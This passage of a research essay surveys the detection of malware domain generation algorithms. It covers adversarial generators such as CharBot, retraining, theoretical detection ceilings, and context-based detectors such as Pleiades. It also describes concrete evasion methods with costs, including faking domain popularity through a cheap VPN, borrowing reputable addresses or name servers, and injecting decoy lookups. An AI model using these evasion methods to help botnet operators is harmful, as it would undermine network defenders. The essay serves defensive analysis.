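The LSTM recovered almost completely against DeepDGA, but only about halfway against CharBot and less against deception_dga. The random forest trained on Alexa names gained nothing against either of the two simple generators. The paper gives the same figure, 98.35%, for the Alexa-trained LSTM on DeepDGA at both 0.1% and 1% false positives, which looks like a copying error, but the traffic-trained LSTM's 94.5% also supports a near-complete recovery against DeepDGA.

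Secondary accounts of this experiment differ from its reported results. Pelayo-Benedet and Rodríguez write that 79.80% of CharBot's names still evaded detection after retraining, but that figure matches nothing in Peck and colleagues' tables. The tables show that the Alexa-trained LSTM still missed 44.8% of the names and the forest 98.2%.

Retraining on CharBot also made the LSTM slightly worse at its main job, detecting ordinary malware names. Its true positive rate fell only from 96.8% to 95.5%, but that means it missed 40% more of them. A defender who faces plenty of ordinary malware and no CharBot would be right not to retrain.

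At a false positive rate of 1%, the retrained LSTM detected 81% of CharBot's names and the random forest detected 64%. Peck and colleagues thought that false positive rate was too high for the results to be useful.

### Training against the hardest names

Adding a fixed batch of names is the plainest form of adversarial training. A more demanding form makes new names in every round of training, choosing the ones that the current model finds hardest. Grumer (2019), in *Hardening DGA Classifiers Using Adversarial Attacks and IVAP*, tried this on the LSTM from the CharBot experiments. Ordinary retraining gave a detection rate of 82.7% for CharBot. Adding 100,000 specially chosen names raised it to 87.2% in the best of three versions and changed almost nothing in the other two. (The thesis is unclear about the threshold, but 82.7% is so close to Peck and colleagues' 81% that it was probably 1%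 false positives.)

The result may have been disappointing more because of the method than the idea. To find the hardest names, Grumer needed to know how each character change would affect the model's error, but could not calculate this through the LSTM's embedding layer. Grumer used an estimate instead and concluded that it was too inaccurate.

*Towards Robust Domain Generation Algorithm Classification*, the 2024 study with 32 white-box attacks, avoids this difficulty by perturbing the embedding layer's output during training, as well as training on altered names. Before this training, 19 of the attacks got nearly every name past the detector. Afterwards the detector was much more robust and also did better on ordinary malware, including unfamiliar families. The study therefore did not find the trade-off that Peck and colleagues and Sidi and colleagues observed. However, resisting white-box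 attacks does not show that the detector would resist a generator such as CharBot, which creates names without using any detector.

### Generators outside the training data

In Peck and colleagues' tests, retraining on one adversarial generator sometimes helped against another. Training the Alexa-based LSTM on CharBot names raised its detection of DeepDGA from 34% to 93%, almost as high as training on DeepDGA itself, but the CharBot-trained model detected only 20% of deception_dga's names. In general, examples from the harder-to-detect generators helped against DeepDGA, but training on DeepDGA hardly helped against them. The LSTM trained on DeepDGA detected just 12% of CharBot's names.

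Retraining on one generator can also make detectors worse against another. After Sidi and colleagues retrained their detectors on MaskDGA, the average F1 score against DeepDGA dropped from 0.78 to 0.67. In results from Zheng and colleagues (2021), summarised by Pelayo-Benedet and Rodríguez, retraining raised detection of a known adversarial generator from 63% to 92%, but detection of unseen ones stayed at about 56%. If these are accuracies on equal numbers of benign and malicious names, 56% is little better than guessing.

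Attackers can also automate their next move. Pregardier and colleagues (2025) built TITAN DGA, a generator that retrains on those of its own names that got past the detector. According to Pelayo-Benedet and Rodríguez, even rigorous retraining of the detector failed to contain it. This is the closest the literature comes to a contest with machine learning on both sides, but in the laboratory the generator readily gets the feedback it needs, and no updates have to reach infected machines. A botnet operator does not normally see which names a company's detector flagged, and would have to buy the product or train a substitute. The operator would also have to send every improved version to the infected machines, with the drawbacks described earlier.

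### Detectors age even when nobody attacks them

Lee and colleagues trained their own detector and ten earlier ones on names from 2017 to 2019, then tested them on each year from 2020 to 2025 without retraining. The malicious names came from DGArchive and the benign ones from the Alexa and Tranco lists.

| Detector | Benign names flagged, 2020 | 2025 | Generated names missed, 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
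| LSTM of Woodbridge and colleagues | 3.8% | 12.0% | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| Hybrid of convolutional network and LSTM | 2.3% | 7.1% | 7.0% | 10.6% |
| Lee and colleagues' detector | 3.3% | 9.7% | 4.0% | 6.7% |

False alarms tripled, while misses rose by about half or two thirds, so most of the decay had nothing to do with malware authors. People register new kinds of names, and a detector trained on website names from 2019 flags some of them as suspicious. One false alarm was jgpnis, short for the public transport service in the Serbian city of Niš.

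Some of the decay may come from the data. Most of the rise in false alarms came between 2023 and 2024. By then the Alexa list had ended, and the yearly supply of benign names had shrunk from 15.6 million in 2022 to 1.9 million in 2024. The number of malware families in the data grew by one to six a year until 2024, when it jumped from 81 to 148. That jump looks more like an addition to the archive than a surge in new malware. Still, unfamiliar families are harder to detect. Lee and colleagues' detector missed 14.4% of names from the 83 families absent from its training data, against 5.2% of names overall. It had the lowest miss rate on unfamiliar families of the four detectors they compared in this way.

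Retraining every year helped only briefly, and even models trained on 2023 data got noticeably worse within a year or two. Updating an existing model with a single pass over each new year's names generally worked better than starting again on all the accumulated data, and Lee and colleagues had to adjust only the final layers of their own detector. Both methods need a steady supply of correct labels. A defender therefore has to retrain regularly anyway, and the extra work of countering one adversarial generator is mainly finding it.

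None of these detectors ran at a false positive rate near 0.1%. At a threshold strict enough for daily use, they would all have missed more generated domains.

### Two ceilings

The uneven results leave open whether more data or a better network could eventually catch CharBot. Two simple inequalities limit what any classifier that uses only the domain name can achieve.

Let $P(x)$ be the probability that a lookup by the malware is for the name $x$, and $Q(x)$ the probability that a benign lookup is. A classifier flags some set $A$ of names. Its true positive rate is the sum of $P(x)$ over $A$, and its false positive rate is the sum of $Q(x)$ over $A$. Therefore

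$$\text{TPR} - \text{FPR} = \sum_{x \in A} \big(P(x) - Q(x)\big) \le \sum_{x:\,P(x) > Q(x)} \big(P(x) - Q(x)\big) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|$$

The middle expression is the largest value the sum can take, because the best set contains exactly the names that are more likely under the malware than in benign traffic. The last expression is the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they share no names. With a distance of 0.5, a classifier that wrongly flags 0.1% of benign names can catch at most 50.1% of malicious ones.

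That ceiling is often far too generous at low false positive rates. Suppose that no name is more than $k$ times likelier under the generator than among benign names, so $P(x) \le k\,Q(x)$ for every $x$. Summing over the flagged names gives

$$\text{TPR} = \sum_{x \in A} P(x) \le k \sum_{x \in A} Q(x) = k \cdot \text{FPR}$$

A generator might copy half of benign traffic exactly and never produce the other half. Each name it produces is then twice as likely under the generator as in benign traffic, so $k = 2$ and the total variation distance is 0.5.

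| False positive rate | Highest TPR by total variation | Highest TPR by likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50.1% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 51% | 2% |
| 10% | 60% | 20% |
| 50% | 100% | 100% |

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, even the best possible classifier misses 99.8% of this generator's names, however much data it trains on. Retraining can therefore raise a detector's catch rate to at most 0.2% at that false-positive rate.

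Letting the detector reject uncertain judgements does not remove either ceiling. Grumer's thesis also tests Venn-Abers predictors, which give each judgement a lower and an upper probability and reject it when the two are too far apart, and reports that they are an effective defence against CharBot. But someone must still block the rejected names or let them through, and the combined system, including that decision, is still a classifier.

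### Has CharBot reached the ceiling?

The inequalities also show how much the two distributions must differ, at minimum, for a classifier to achieve a given result. The LSTM retrained on CharBot caught 81.1% of its names at 1% false positives, so the total variation distance between CharBot's names and Alexa names is at least 0.80. Peck and colleagues' own figures therefore show that a classifier can tell the two apart rather well, though not at the false positive rate that matters, whereas they had argued that it could hardly do so. By the second inequality, catching 55.2% at 0.1% false positives requires some names to be at least 552 times likelier under CharBot than among benign names.

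The forest's failure looks even less inevitable. It caught 1.8% of CharBot's names at a 0.1% false positive rate but 64.3% at 1%. A defender could use the looser threshold and then discard nine out of ten flags at random. This would cut the false positive rate to 0.1% and still leave 6.4% of CharBot's names flagged, more than three times as many as the strict threshold catches. Since discarding flags at random beats the strict threshold, the 26 features must still hold information that the detector doesn't use.

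In principle, a classifier that saw complete names and knew every registered one could separate CharBot's names from benign ones almost perfectly. Peck and colleagues looked up 500 CharBot names and found none registered, so with 95% confidence fewer than 0.6% of all CharBot names are registered. The benign names in their data came from popular or regularly visited sites, and nearly all were registered. The two sets barely overlap, so the total variation distance between them must be about 0.99 or more.

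A neural network learns patterns of letters, which cannot reveal whether anyone has registered wixipe4ia.net. Its ceilings are those for the patterns it can learn, which are never higher than the ceilings for complete names and may be much lower. A single registration lookup supplies the missing fact. The lookup is not enough on its own, because mistyped addresses can be unregistered too, and because the one name the operator is using must be registered to work. An attacker could defeat any name-only classifier by generating names that match benign traffic exactly, but those names would already belong to someone else.

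Peck and colleagues considered a defence that does use complete names: flagging any name that differs by one or two characters from a popular one. They doubted that it was practical, because CharBot can produce some 1.8 billion names from a list of 10,000. But instead of storing all of those, the defender can store each listed name with every possible pair of characters blanked out. A 16-character name has 120 such pairs, so the table would have only 1.2 million entries for CharBot's list, or 120 million for a list of a million names. Checking an incoming name would take about 120 lookups. Their stronger objection is that the attacker can start from a different list of legitimate names, or insert and delete characters as well as replace them. It is also unknown how many innocent names the rule would flag.

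### What the false positive rate does to the workload

The insistence on a false positive rate of 0.1% comes from the volume of benign lookups. On a network with 10 million a day, a rate of 0.1% produces 10,000 false alarms a day, and a rate of 3% produces 300,000. An analyst who spent one minute on each alarm would need about 21 eight-hour days to check one day's alarms at 0.1%, and 625 at 3%.

If 20 infected machines each look up 500 generated names a day, they add 10,000 malicious lookups. A detector that catches 55.2% of them at 0.1% false positives raises 5,520 correct alarms along with the 10,000 false ones, so about one alarm in three is right. At 3% false positives, even a detector that caught every malicious name would be right only about once in 31 alarms. Most of the detectors that Lee and colleagues tested exceeded 3%, and the LSTM's 12% in 2025 would mean 1.2 million false alarms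 a day.

Real workloads are lighter than this because many lookups repeat the same few names and lists of harmless domains remove some alarms. A 90% reduction, the most that such lists achieved at Aachen, would leave 1,000 and 30,000 alarms a day. A large organisation could perhaps manage 1,000 with some automatic sorting. If the system blocks names without an analyst's approval, nobody has to read the alarms, but every false positive may cut somebody off from a legitimate site.

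### When retraining is enough

Retraining that raises the detection rate from 6% to 55% adds little to the operator's costs, while the last few percentage points add a great deal. Suppose that the defender blocks every flagged name at once, that the operator registers names without testing them first, and that the detector's errors are independent. If the detector catches 55.2% of names, a single registered name gets through 45% of the time, and five names give a 95% chance that at least one does. The operator pays for four more registrations on the days when the bots need instructions. The same 95% chance would take 36 names against a detector that catches 92%, and about 150 against one that catches 98%. An operator who tests names on a home-made classifier would need fewer in every case.

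Retraining takes little effort and is sufficient when the generator leaves a pattern that the detector can learn and ordinary names lack. DeepDGA against the LSTM is the best-documented case. One company's analysis then protects all its customers, while the operator has to write another generator and install it on machines that may no longer be reachable. The attacker therefore has more work to do than the defender, and gains only the time between the first infection and the new model. The length of that period depends on how quickly somebody notices, and three days of computing add little to it.

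Retraining the forest trained on Alexa names was useless against CharBot. The defender could repeat it every night for the price of the electricity and still miss 98% of the names. The asymmetry is between the attacker's afternoon of programming and whatever the defender must spend on a better detector or on information that the name does not contain. Comparing the cost of a generator with the cost of a retraining run would make the two sides look evenly matched, but that comparison is meaningless because retraining does not undo the attack.

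## Detection that does not rely on the name

A name-only classifier fails against CharBot because the attacker controls its entire input. Context-based detection uses other information, such as the number of failed lookups from a machine, a domain's registration date and its server's location. Attackers can change these too, but some of the changes have drawbacks for them.

An operator who replaces a random-letter generator with CharBot gets as many names as before at the same price, and the bots find the server just as reliably. Changing the characters of the name therefore takes only an afternoon of programming. A signal is hard to fake if changing it takes money or time, or makes the operator lose contact with some of the bots. Defenders gain something from such a signal even when the attacker evades it.

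| Signal | How an operator can change it | What the operator gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Characters of the name | Use another generator | Almost nothing |
| Hosting | Move the server, or list extra addresses for the domain | Rent for a new server; extra addresses are free |
| Registration age and length | Register earlier or for longer | Waiting time and fees |
| Number of failed lookups | Let each bot try fewer names, or register one that the bots try early | Contact with some bots, or more frequent registrations |
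| Which machines ask for the same names | Give groups of bots different seeds | A separate registered name for each group |

### How Pleiades groups failed lookups

Pleiades, the 2012 system that finds infected machines from their failed lookups, uses both the names and the machines that asked for them. Antonakakis, Perdisci and colleagues, in *From Throw-Away Traffic to Bots*, describe six steps:

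1. Record for one day which machine made each failed lookup.
2. Divide the failed names into groups of ten, compute 33 statistics for each group (such as average length, entropy and the frequency of letter sequences), and cluster the groups with similar statistics.
3. Separately, cluster the names according to which machines looked them up.
4. Keep only sets of at least 40 names that both methods put together.
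5. Compare each set with known DGAs and with popular websites. Discard sets that look mixed or legitimate, and label the others as a known or a new DGA.
6. Train two models on each new DGA, one to recognise other infected machines and one to find the control server's name among those machines' successful lookups.

The third step starts from a table $M$ with a row for each machine and a column for each failed name. If machine $i$ looked up $k_i$ different failed names, it gets a weight proportional to $1/k_i$ in each of their columns and 0 in all the others. Pleiades then scales every column to add up to 1 and computes the similarity of two names $a$ and $b$ as

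$$S_{ab} = \sum_i M_{ia}\,M_{ib}$$

The entry of $S$ for two names is above zero only if at least one machine looked up both. Two people rarely make the same typing error on the same day, whereas bots with the same generator and seed look up names from the same list. The weights limit the influence of any machine with a huge number of failed lookups. Pleiades then uses the leading eigenvectors of $S$ to reduce each name to 15 numbers, and clusters names whose numbers are close.

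Antonakakis and colleagues ran the system for 15 months at a large North American internet provider that served over two million machines a day. The system found twelve DGAs, six of them new to researchers.

### Why ordinary-looking names do not hide a noisy bot

In the provider's traffic, about 90% of machines looked up fewer than ten failed names a day. If the operator has registered only one of 500 CharBot names, a bot trying them may fail hundreds of times. The number of failures makes the bot stand out, however harmless each name looks.

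Counting failed lookups is not enough by itself, though. About 187,600 machines a day had at least one, so the remaining 10% would be nearly 19,000, far too many to investigate. A defender needs a higher threshold or a way to tell bots from misconfigured printers, which the clustering helps provide.

The published version of Pleiades might still miss CharBot. Two of its steps depend on the names' statistics, and it discards sets of names that resemble those of popular websites. Its examples of legitimate names were the 10,000 most popular domains on the Alexa list, which CharBot's names closely resemble. A defender could still group names by the machines that look them up and drop the rule that discards legitimate-looking sets, but this would produce more false alarms.

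The operator can also make the bots quieter. Suppose that the generator produces $N$ names a day, each bot tries $q$ of them at random and the operator registers $r$. The share of bots that find the server that day is approximately

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{r}{N}\right)^q$$

Each Conficker C bot tried only 500 of the day's 50,000 names, so the operator would have had to register about 70 names to reach half the bots in a day. If each bot tried nine names, to stay below ten failed lookups, the operator would have had to register about 3,700. A shorter list would reduce that number, but defenders can easily block a list of nine names.

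A cheaper solution is to have all the bots try the names in the same order and to register the first one every day. The bots then leave no failures, because their first attempt succeeds. But if defenders block that name, the bots have to go further down the list, and the failures return. The long list that makes blocking difficult helps the operator only if the bots work through it, and doing so produces the failures that expose them.

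### Popularity instead of spelling

Abbink (2017), in *Popularity-based Detection of Domain Generation Algorithms*, designed a detector for botnets that switch to benign-looking names. (Abbink and Doerr published part of this thesis as a conference paper the same year.) The detector needs only three facts about each lookup: the machine, the domain and the date. It keeps domains that machines on the network looked up on one, two or three consecutive days and at no other time, since a generated domain is usually in use only briefly. About a fifth of all domains passed this filter. For each of these, the method collects the machines that asked for it, adds machines linked to them through other suspicious domains, and compares the resulting sets $A$ and $B$ for every two domains:

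$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The detector assigns the two domains to the same botnet if at least 70% of all the machines in the two sets combined appear in both.

Abbink tested this on traffic from 22,329 machines at Delft University of Technology, with simulated infections on 220 of them. The simulated bots used either the random-looking names of the Locky ransomware or names made from English words, such as besprinklingbanc.org. The detector found all 200 generated domains in both cases. Phoenix, an older system that classifies names by their linguistic features, found 38.5% of the Locky names and 23.25% of the English ones. The change in names did not affect the new detector because it does not use their spelling.

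The false alarms were much worse. Before clustering, the detector marked 72,282 domains as suspicious, of which only the 200 were known to be malicious. Clustering the real traffic over two weeks produced 7,041 sets, and a person who read them found 18 that looked suspicious. One belonged to an advertising network, and nobody could establish what the other 17 were. Each of the 17 apparently came from a single machine, and an infection on one machine is hard to distinguish from one person's unusual browsing. Requiring an average of two machines per domain cut the output to a manageable 22 sets, but this filter would probably have removed the 17 unexplained sets too.

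The detector also takes three days to flag a new generated domain, by which time the bots have received their instructions. The older methods needed at most two hours, according to Abbink. The operator can evade the detector by using each domain for longer than three days, which gives defenders more time to block the domain, or by dividing the bots among many seeds. With a thousand seeds, no two groups of bots share a list of domains, but the operator must register a thousand names to reach them all.

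Abbink also reimplemented Pleiades, but the copy detected almost nothing. This is weak evidence against the original, because the copy also found only 2% of the random-looking names. It could not finish a day of the Delft traffic on a server with 200 gigabytes of memory, although the original had handled a far larger network.

### What the reply adds

The DNS reply for the name the operator registered is another source of evidence. In *Inline Detection of DGA Domains Using Side Information*, Sivaguru, Peck and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers on nine facts from such replies, including the number of addresses, the countries and networks these belong to, and how long other servers may store the answer.

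These facts alone detected only 16% of ordinary generated domains from real traffic, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Adding them to 26 features of the name raised a random forest's detection rate from 97.4% to 99.4%, which cut the number of missed domains by more than three quarters. The test data did not include dictionary families.

Sivaguru and colleagues then tried CharBot. They knew of no malware that used it, so they had no real replies for its names. Instead, they paired 1,000 CharBot names with the replies for 1,000 randomly chosen generated domains from real traffic, and repeated this five times with different replies.

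| Classifier | Information used | CharBot names detected |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Reply | 1.7% |
| Random forest | Name features | 3.8% |
| Random forest | Name features and reply | 20.1% |
| LSTM | Name | 8.0% |
| LSTM and forest | Name and reply | 15.0% |
| LSTM and forest | Name, name features and reply | 15.8% |

Pelayo-Benedet and Rodríguez state that about 80% of CharBot's names still went undetected. This is correct for the best of these classifiers, but the other five missed between 84% and 98%. Sivaguru and colleagues conclude only that side information makes detection more robust, which is true but doesn't show how many names are still missed. If the errors are independent, an operator who registers two names has a 96% chance that the best classifier misses at least one.

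Using the borrowed replies also assumes that someone careful enough to adopt CharBot would host domains as other criminals do. More careful hosting would probably lower the 20%. But none of the classifiers had trained on CharBot names, and in the earlier experiments, retraining a name-only LSTM on them had raised its detection rate to over 50%. The study did not test retraining and side information together.

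The reply was more useful for reducing false alarms. In one day of real traffic, with 66 million lookups, the LSTM flagged 3.4% of the lookups for domains not in DGArchive, while the forest that used both kinds of information flagged 1.1%. Some of the flagged domains may have been malicious ones that the archive lacked, but 1.1% is still about ten times the rate that operators tolerate.

### Hiding in the graph

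Four of the researchers behind Pleiades later helped to attack it. In *Practical Attacks Against Graph-based Clustering*, Chen, Nadji and colleagues (2017) treated Pleiades' table of machines and failed names as a graph, with a line from each machine to every name it looked up, and found two ways to spoil the clusters.

In targeted noise injection, each time a bot looks up a generated domain, it also looks up a nonexistent decoy with a different letter distribution. Because the same bots look up both, the decoys end up in the same cluster as the generated domains, and the cluster becomes too mixed for the classifier to label. In the small-community attack, the bots look up fewer of the same names, so their part of the graph breaks into small pieces, which the algorithm tends to merge with unrelated traffic.

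Chen and colleagues considered attackers with three levels of access. The best informed had the defender's entire dataset, which the researchers thought realistic only for the most sophisticated attackers, such as states. The second group had similar data from another large network. The least informed had only data from their own infected machines and public threat reports, yet they could make 84% of clusters too noisy to use and evade clustering 75% of the time. Even these attackers, however, knew the features, algorithms and settings of Pleiades, and could either query its classifier or build a substitute.

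Simple changes to the system's settings cut the share of ruined clusters to 0.2% and the rate of evasion to 25%. That is a far better recovery than retraining achieved against CharBot, and it required no new data. Noise injection also doubles the number of failed lookups, which makes the attacker easier to find by counting them. Breaking up the graph does not have this side effect, but it leaves the bots with fewer names in common, so a single registered name reaches fewer of them. Chen and colleagues still judged that both attacks demanded little of the attacker, because the bots could evade clustering without behaving very unusually or losing much contact.

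### Buying a good reputation

Many companies use DNS reputation systems to decide which domains to block. These systems score a domain by its age, popularity, hosting and similar facts, and they cover spam and phishing as well as malware. Sivaguru and colleagues called side information "a lot harder to manipulate" than the name. Galloway, Karakolios and colleagues later worked out the cost of manipulating it in *Practical Attacks Against DNS Reputation Systems*.

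Because commercial systems are secret, the researchers first built a reference model, a random forest with 43 features from earlier research. It detected 99.1% of malicious domains, with a false positive rate between 1% and 2%. They then looked for ways to get 200 of those domains past it.

The owner of a domain can make it look more reputable by listing several addresses for it, including some that belong to other people's reputable websites. A bot tries the addresses in turn until it reaches the real server, while the reputation system counts the reputable ones in the domain's favour. Registering the domain for longer also helps. The most effective method is to fake popularity. Galloway and colleagues paid $10 for a month of a VPN service, which gave them thousands of internet addresses, and used these to look up their own domain through two large public DNS services. With about 9,000 lookups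 a day, the domain entered Tranco's top million within 10 days and its top 500,000 within 14.

| Attack on the reference model | Domains that evaded it | Time | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed addresses | 10% | under a day | $0 |
| Borrowed addresses, two-year registration | 60% | under a day | $15 |
| Borrowed addresses, place in the top million | 92% | under 10 days | $10 |
| Place in the top 500,000 | 100% | under 2 weeks | $10 |

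The costs do not include the domain's first year of registration. Galloway and colleagues calculated the effect of a higher rank for the 200 domains without raising their ranks, but the experiment with their own domain shows that an attacker could do so.

Galloway and colleagues also tested a leading security company's system, with the company's cooperation. Borrowed addresses failed, but borrowed name servers (the machines that answer DNS queries for a domain) worked when combined with a longer registration. Evasion took about a day at $15 a domain, or about two weeks at $10 in total. They report a 100% success rate, but on only a handful of domains. They knew some of the features the system used and had access to the company's list of malicious domains, which sells for about $500,000. An ordinary criminal would have to find the method by trial and error or get it from the paper.

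A botnet that uses a new domain every day would have to prepare each one in advance. At $15 each, preparation would add $5,475 a year to the ordinary fees, or less if the operator registers names only when there are instructions to send. The company in the test also blocks every domain less than 24 hours old, so the operator must register each name at least a day before using it. Registering early gives defenders who have recovered the generator more time to notice which name the operator has chosen.

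Defenders can stop the most effective attack by leaving out popularity, but doing so made the reference model flag more than five times as many benign domains and detect 4.5% fewer malicious ones.

### What context costs the defender

Some context takes time to collect. A system that uses the DNS reply must complete the lookup, then withhold the reply until the classifier has decided. Sivaguru and colleagues left out registration dates because looking them up would have been too slow. Pleiades needs a day of traffic to discover a new DGA, though it can recognise a known one sooner.

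Records of who looked up which domain names are also sensitive, because they show in detail what people do online. At Delft, a separate party held the original records and replaced each machine's address with a code before Abbink saw the data. The detector could still find machines that behaved alike, but someone had to trace a code back to its machine before the machine could be cleaned.

The data can also be expensive. Galloway and colleagues put the price of two weeks of lookups from a large internet provider at $1 million to $10 million. Their model built on these records detected 94.5% of malicious domains, but one built entirely on free sources detected 98.4%, with fewer false positives. An organisation can record its own lookups at little cost, but it may have only one infected machine, which leaves nothing to cluster. It also cannot see lookups that malware sends through an encrypted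 connection to an outside DNS service. In the commercial test, Galloway and colleagues found that malware which did this kept its domain out of the company's system entirely.

Reputation data, then, only adds about $15 and a day's wait to each domain the attacker uses. The defender spends much more, although a security company can spread the cost over all its customers. Failed lookups come closer to reversing this imbalance. Counting them takes little effort on a monitored network, and the botnet's operator can avoid them only by registering names more often, reaching fewer bots or using a list short enough to block. But defenders have to set up this monitoring on each network, whereas CharBot, once written, works against name-only classifiers everywhere.

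## Whether malware authors took part in the arms race

Researchers built all of the adversarial generators described so far and most of the detectors that these generators evaded. Spooren and colleagues call the contest a "dual arms race", and Pelayo-Benedet and Rodríguez also describe an arms race. The term implies that each side changes its methods in response to the other's last change, but malware and detectors could both improve for years without this happening.

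At least three contests go by this name, with different people in each, and a reaction would leave different evidence in each.

| Contest | What would show that one side reacted to the other |
|---|---|
| Researchers who build generators against researchers who build detectors | A paper names the detector or generator that it sets out to beat |
| Malware authors against deployed classifiers | A family switches to names that classifiers find harder, soon after classifiers start blocking the old ones, or its author gives this as the reason |
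| Botnet operators against takedowns | A family changes its seed, its endings or its number of names soon after defenders seize or block the old names |

Timing and direction are only circumstantial evidence. Names made of English words are harder to spot both for a classifier and for an administrator skimming a log, so a switch to words does not show whom the malware author wanted to fool.

### Researchers against researchers

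Researchers were clearly in an arms race with one another. They name their targets in their papers, so their reactions are easy to find. Spooren and colleagues targeted FANCI with deception_dga, Peck and colleagues targeted both FANCI and the LSTM with CharBot, and Grumer then tried to harden the LSTM against CharBot.

Pelayo-Benedet and Rodríguez reviewed 32 studies of the arms race from 2016 to 2025. They searched four academic databases for papers on adversarial learning that also mention DGAs or botnets, and got 1,360 results. They cut these to 182 with an automatic keyword score and to 29 by reading them, then added three from the papers' reference lists. (They report that removing 141 of the 182 papers left 34, but it would leave 41.) Eight of the 32 studies date from 2020, the most of any year, and three to five from each year since.

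Of the 32 studies, 27 propose a defence, but the review classifies only four as mainly about defence. The other 23 propose a defence alongside an attack, so the same research group usually develops both and can respond quickly to its own attack. DeepDGA's developers, for example, could retrain their detector on the generated names the same day, while a malware author would first have to learn that the detector existed.

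About 40% of the studies use generative adversarial networks, but Pelayo-Benedet and Rodríguez find that simple rules such as CharBot's often evade detectors about as well with far fewer resources. They suspect that academics favour complicated architectures, and they think an attacker would usually do better with fixed rules. If they are right, a criminal trying to evade a neural detector would probably use something like CharBot, and a search limited to neural networks inside malware could miss it.

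The review also states that attackers "have begun to employ adversarial techniques" to evade learned detectors, but gives no reference for this. The works it cites in the next few sentences are all academic, including the DeepDGA and MaskDGA papers. A later passage repeats the claim, again without a reference.

The review could not have produced evidence for the claim anyway, because Pelayo-Benedet and Rodríguez excluded blogs, white papers and security advisories, where analysts usually publish their findings about new malware. They acknowledge that this is a significant drawback in cybersecurity and that criminal practice may be ahead of the academic literature. The review is therefore good evidence of what researchers did, but it can't show whether malware authors took part in the arms race.

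### Generators in real malware in 2015

Evidence about criminals has to come from their malware. Plohmann sorted the generators of 40 families by type, using data from September 2015.

| Type | Families | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 34 | 85% |
| Dictionary | 3 | 7.5% |
| Hash | 2 | 5% |
| Permutation | 1 | 2.5% |

Some "arithmetic" generators produce names that a person can pronounce. Simda, for example, alternates consonants and vowels (counting y as a vowel), which gives names such as puvywup.com and gahyfow.com. Some malware authors had evidently thought about how the names looked, or had copied code from someone who had.

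Other malware authors seem to have paid little attention to the arms race. Seven families, including CryptoLocker, Necurs and Ramnit, divide by 25 instead of 26 when they turn numbers into letters, so one letter never appears in the domain names they generate. Plohmann was not sure whether this was deliberate. The missing letter is hard to notice in a single name but easy to spot in a list of a thousand, and an author trying to imitate ordinary names would probably not have left it out.

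These malware authors had good reason to care whether their generated domains were blocked. In 28 of the 40 families, the generator was the malware's only way to find its server, except that five of those 28 also contained a few fixed domains, which they hardly used.

Plohmann's count predates the LSTM of 2016, so it cannot show whether malware authors reacted to neural networks, but it does provide some evidence about their response to earlier detectors. Pleiades, which Antonakakis and colleagues published in August 2012, already used entropy and letter frequencies, and a generator that joins words would have made both less useful. Of Plohmann's 40 families, 25 appeared in 2013 or later. Only three of the 40 used word lists, so at least 22 of the 25 newer families did not. Publishing a statistical detector evidently did not cause a general move to words, although such detectors may never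 have blocked most malware authors' domain names.

### The dates of the dictionary families

The three families with word lists, Suppobox, Matsnu and Gozi, all predate the first neural detectors, which appeared in 2016, so they cannot have been a reply to neural detection. Plohmann's reference for Suppobox is a 2013 paper from the Black Hat security conference, and his reference for Matsnu is a report that the security company Check Point published in July 2015. Gozi was in his data by September 2015. Suppobox nonetheless evaded the LSTM more often than any adversarial generator in the Zaragoza benchmark.

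Malware authors may have been responding to older detectors, or to people who read logs, when they wrote these families. The timing is consistent with either, and neither Plohmann's slides nor the papers on detection record a motive. Neural networks had trouble with these names because the networks' designers inherited an existing problem.

The research literature can also give a misleading impression of how common word-based generators were. *Detecting DGA domains with recurrent neural networks and side information* (2018) says in its abstract that "many DGAs use English wordlists", though Plohmann had counted three in 40. The paper scores how much a family's names look like English, which may partly explain the claim, since a name can resemble English without consisting entirely of words. *Hacker Tactics Part 1 Domain Generation Algorithms*, an article by the security vendor Anomali, puts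 entirely word-based generators at about 5% of known families. The article is undated, but it uses 31 August 2017 as an example date, so it was probably written around then.

The difference between 7.5% and 5% does not show a decline, because even if Plohmann's 40 families were a random sample, three in 40 would be compatible with a true share of about 2% to 20%. Word-based families were still few enough for Patsakis and Casino (2019) to collect what they describe as all the known ones in one dataset.

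### What changed after 2016

DGArchive grew from eight families in late 2014 to the 94 that Drichel (2022) used and the 148 in Lee and colleagues' data for 2024. These totals do not show how many of the newer families use word lists, so the 2015 figure of 85% for arithmetic generators may no longer hold.

HYDRAS, the dataset behind *Intercepting Hail Hydra*, covers 105 families and gives some idea of the situation around 2020. Its compilers marked three entries as adversarial, and all three come from researchers. Two are versions of deception_dga, and the third is Khaos, a neural generator that Yun and colleagues published in 2020.

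The results also depend on whether one counts names or families. Four families (Virut, Gameover, Murofet and Necurs) supply 77% of the dataset's 95 million names, while Suppobox, Matsnu and Gozi together supply 0.3%. Counting names mostly measures how long each family's lists are, and counting families gives a botnet of a million machines the same weight as an abandoned experiment. Neither count measures how many infected machines use names that a classifier would miss.

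Selecting families by their number of recorded names can also make a test too easy. Spooren and colleagues tested 26 families and required each to have at least 100,000 recorded names. HYDRAS contains 98,304 names from Suppobox and 40,050 from Matsnu, so on those figures both would miss the cutoff, Suppobox only narrowly. Of Plohmann's three dictionary families, Spooren and colleagues tested only Gozi.

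Some malware from after 2016 generated domain names that were easy to detect. In 2017, attackers hid malware in official downloads of CCleaner, a program for cleaning up Windows. The malware's generated names are hexadecimal strings of a fixed length, and according to *Intercepting Hail Hydra*, checking for that pattern separates them from benign names with almost 100% accuracy. The attackers used these easily detected names even though they were skilled enough to compromise a software company's releases.

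Nymaim, a family that installs other malware, is the best candidate for malware that changed its domain generator in response to classifiers. Its original generator produced random letters, but a version that analysts described in 2018 joined words from two lists. HYDRAS includes both versions. The timing is consistent with a response to neural detectors, which were two years old by then, but other malware had used word lists since at least 2013, and such names are also hard to catch for older detectors that rely on letter statistics. Showing that neural networks prompted the switch would require a statement from Nymaim's author or a record that a product using such a network had begun to block the old names.

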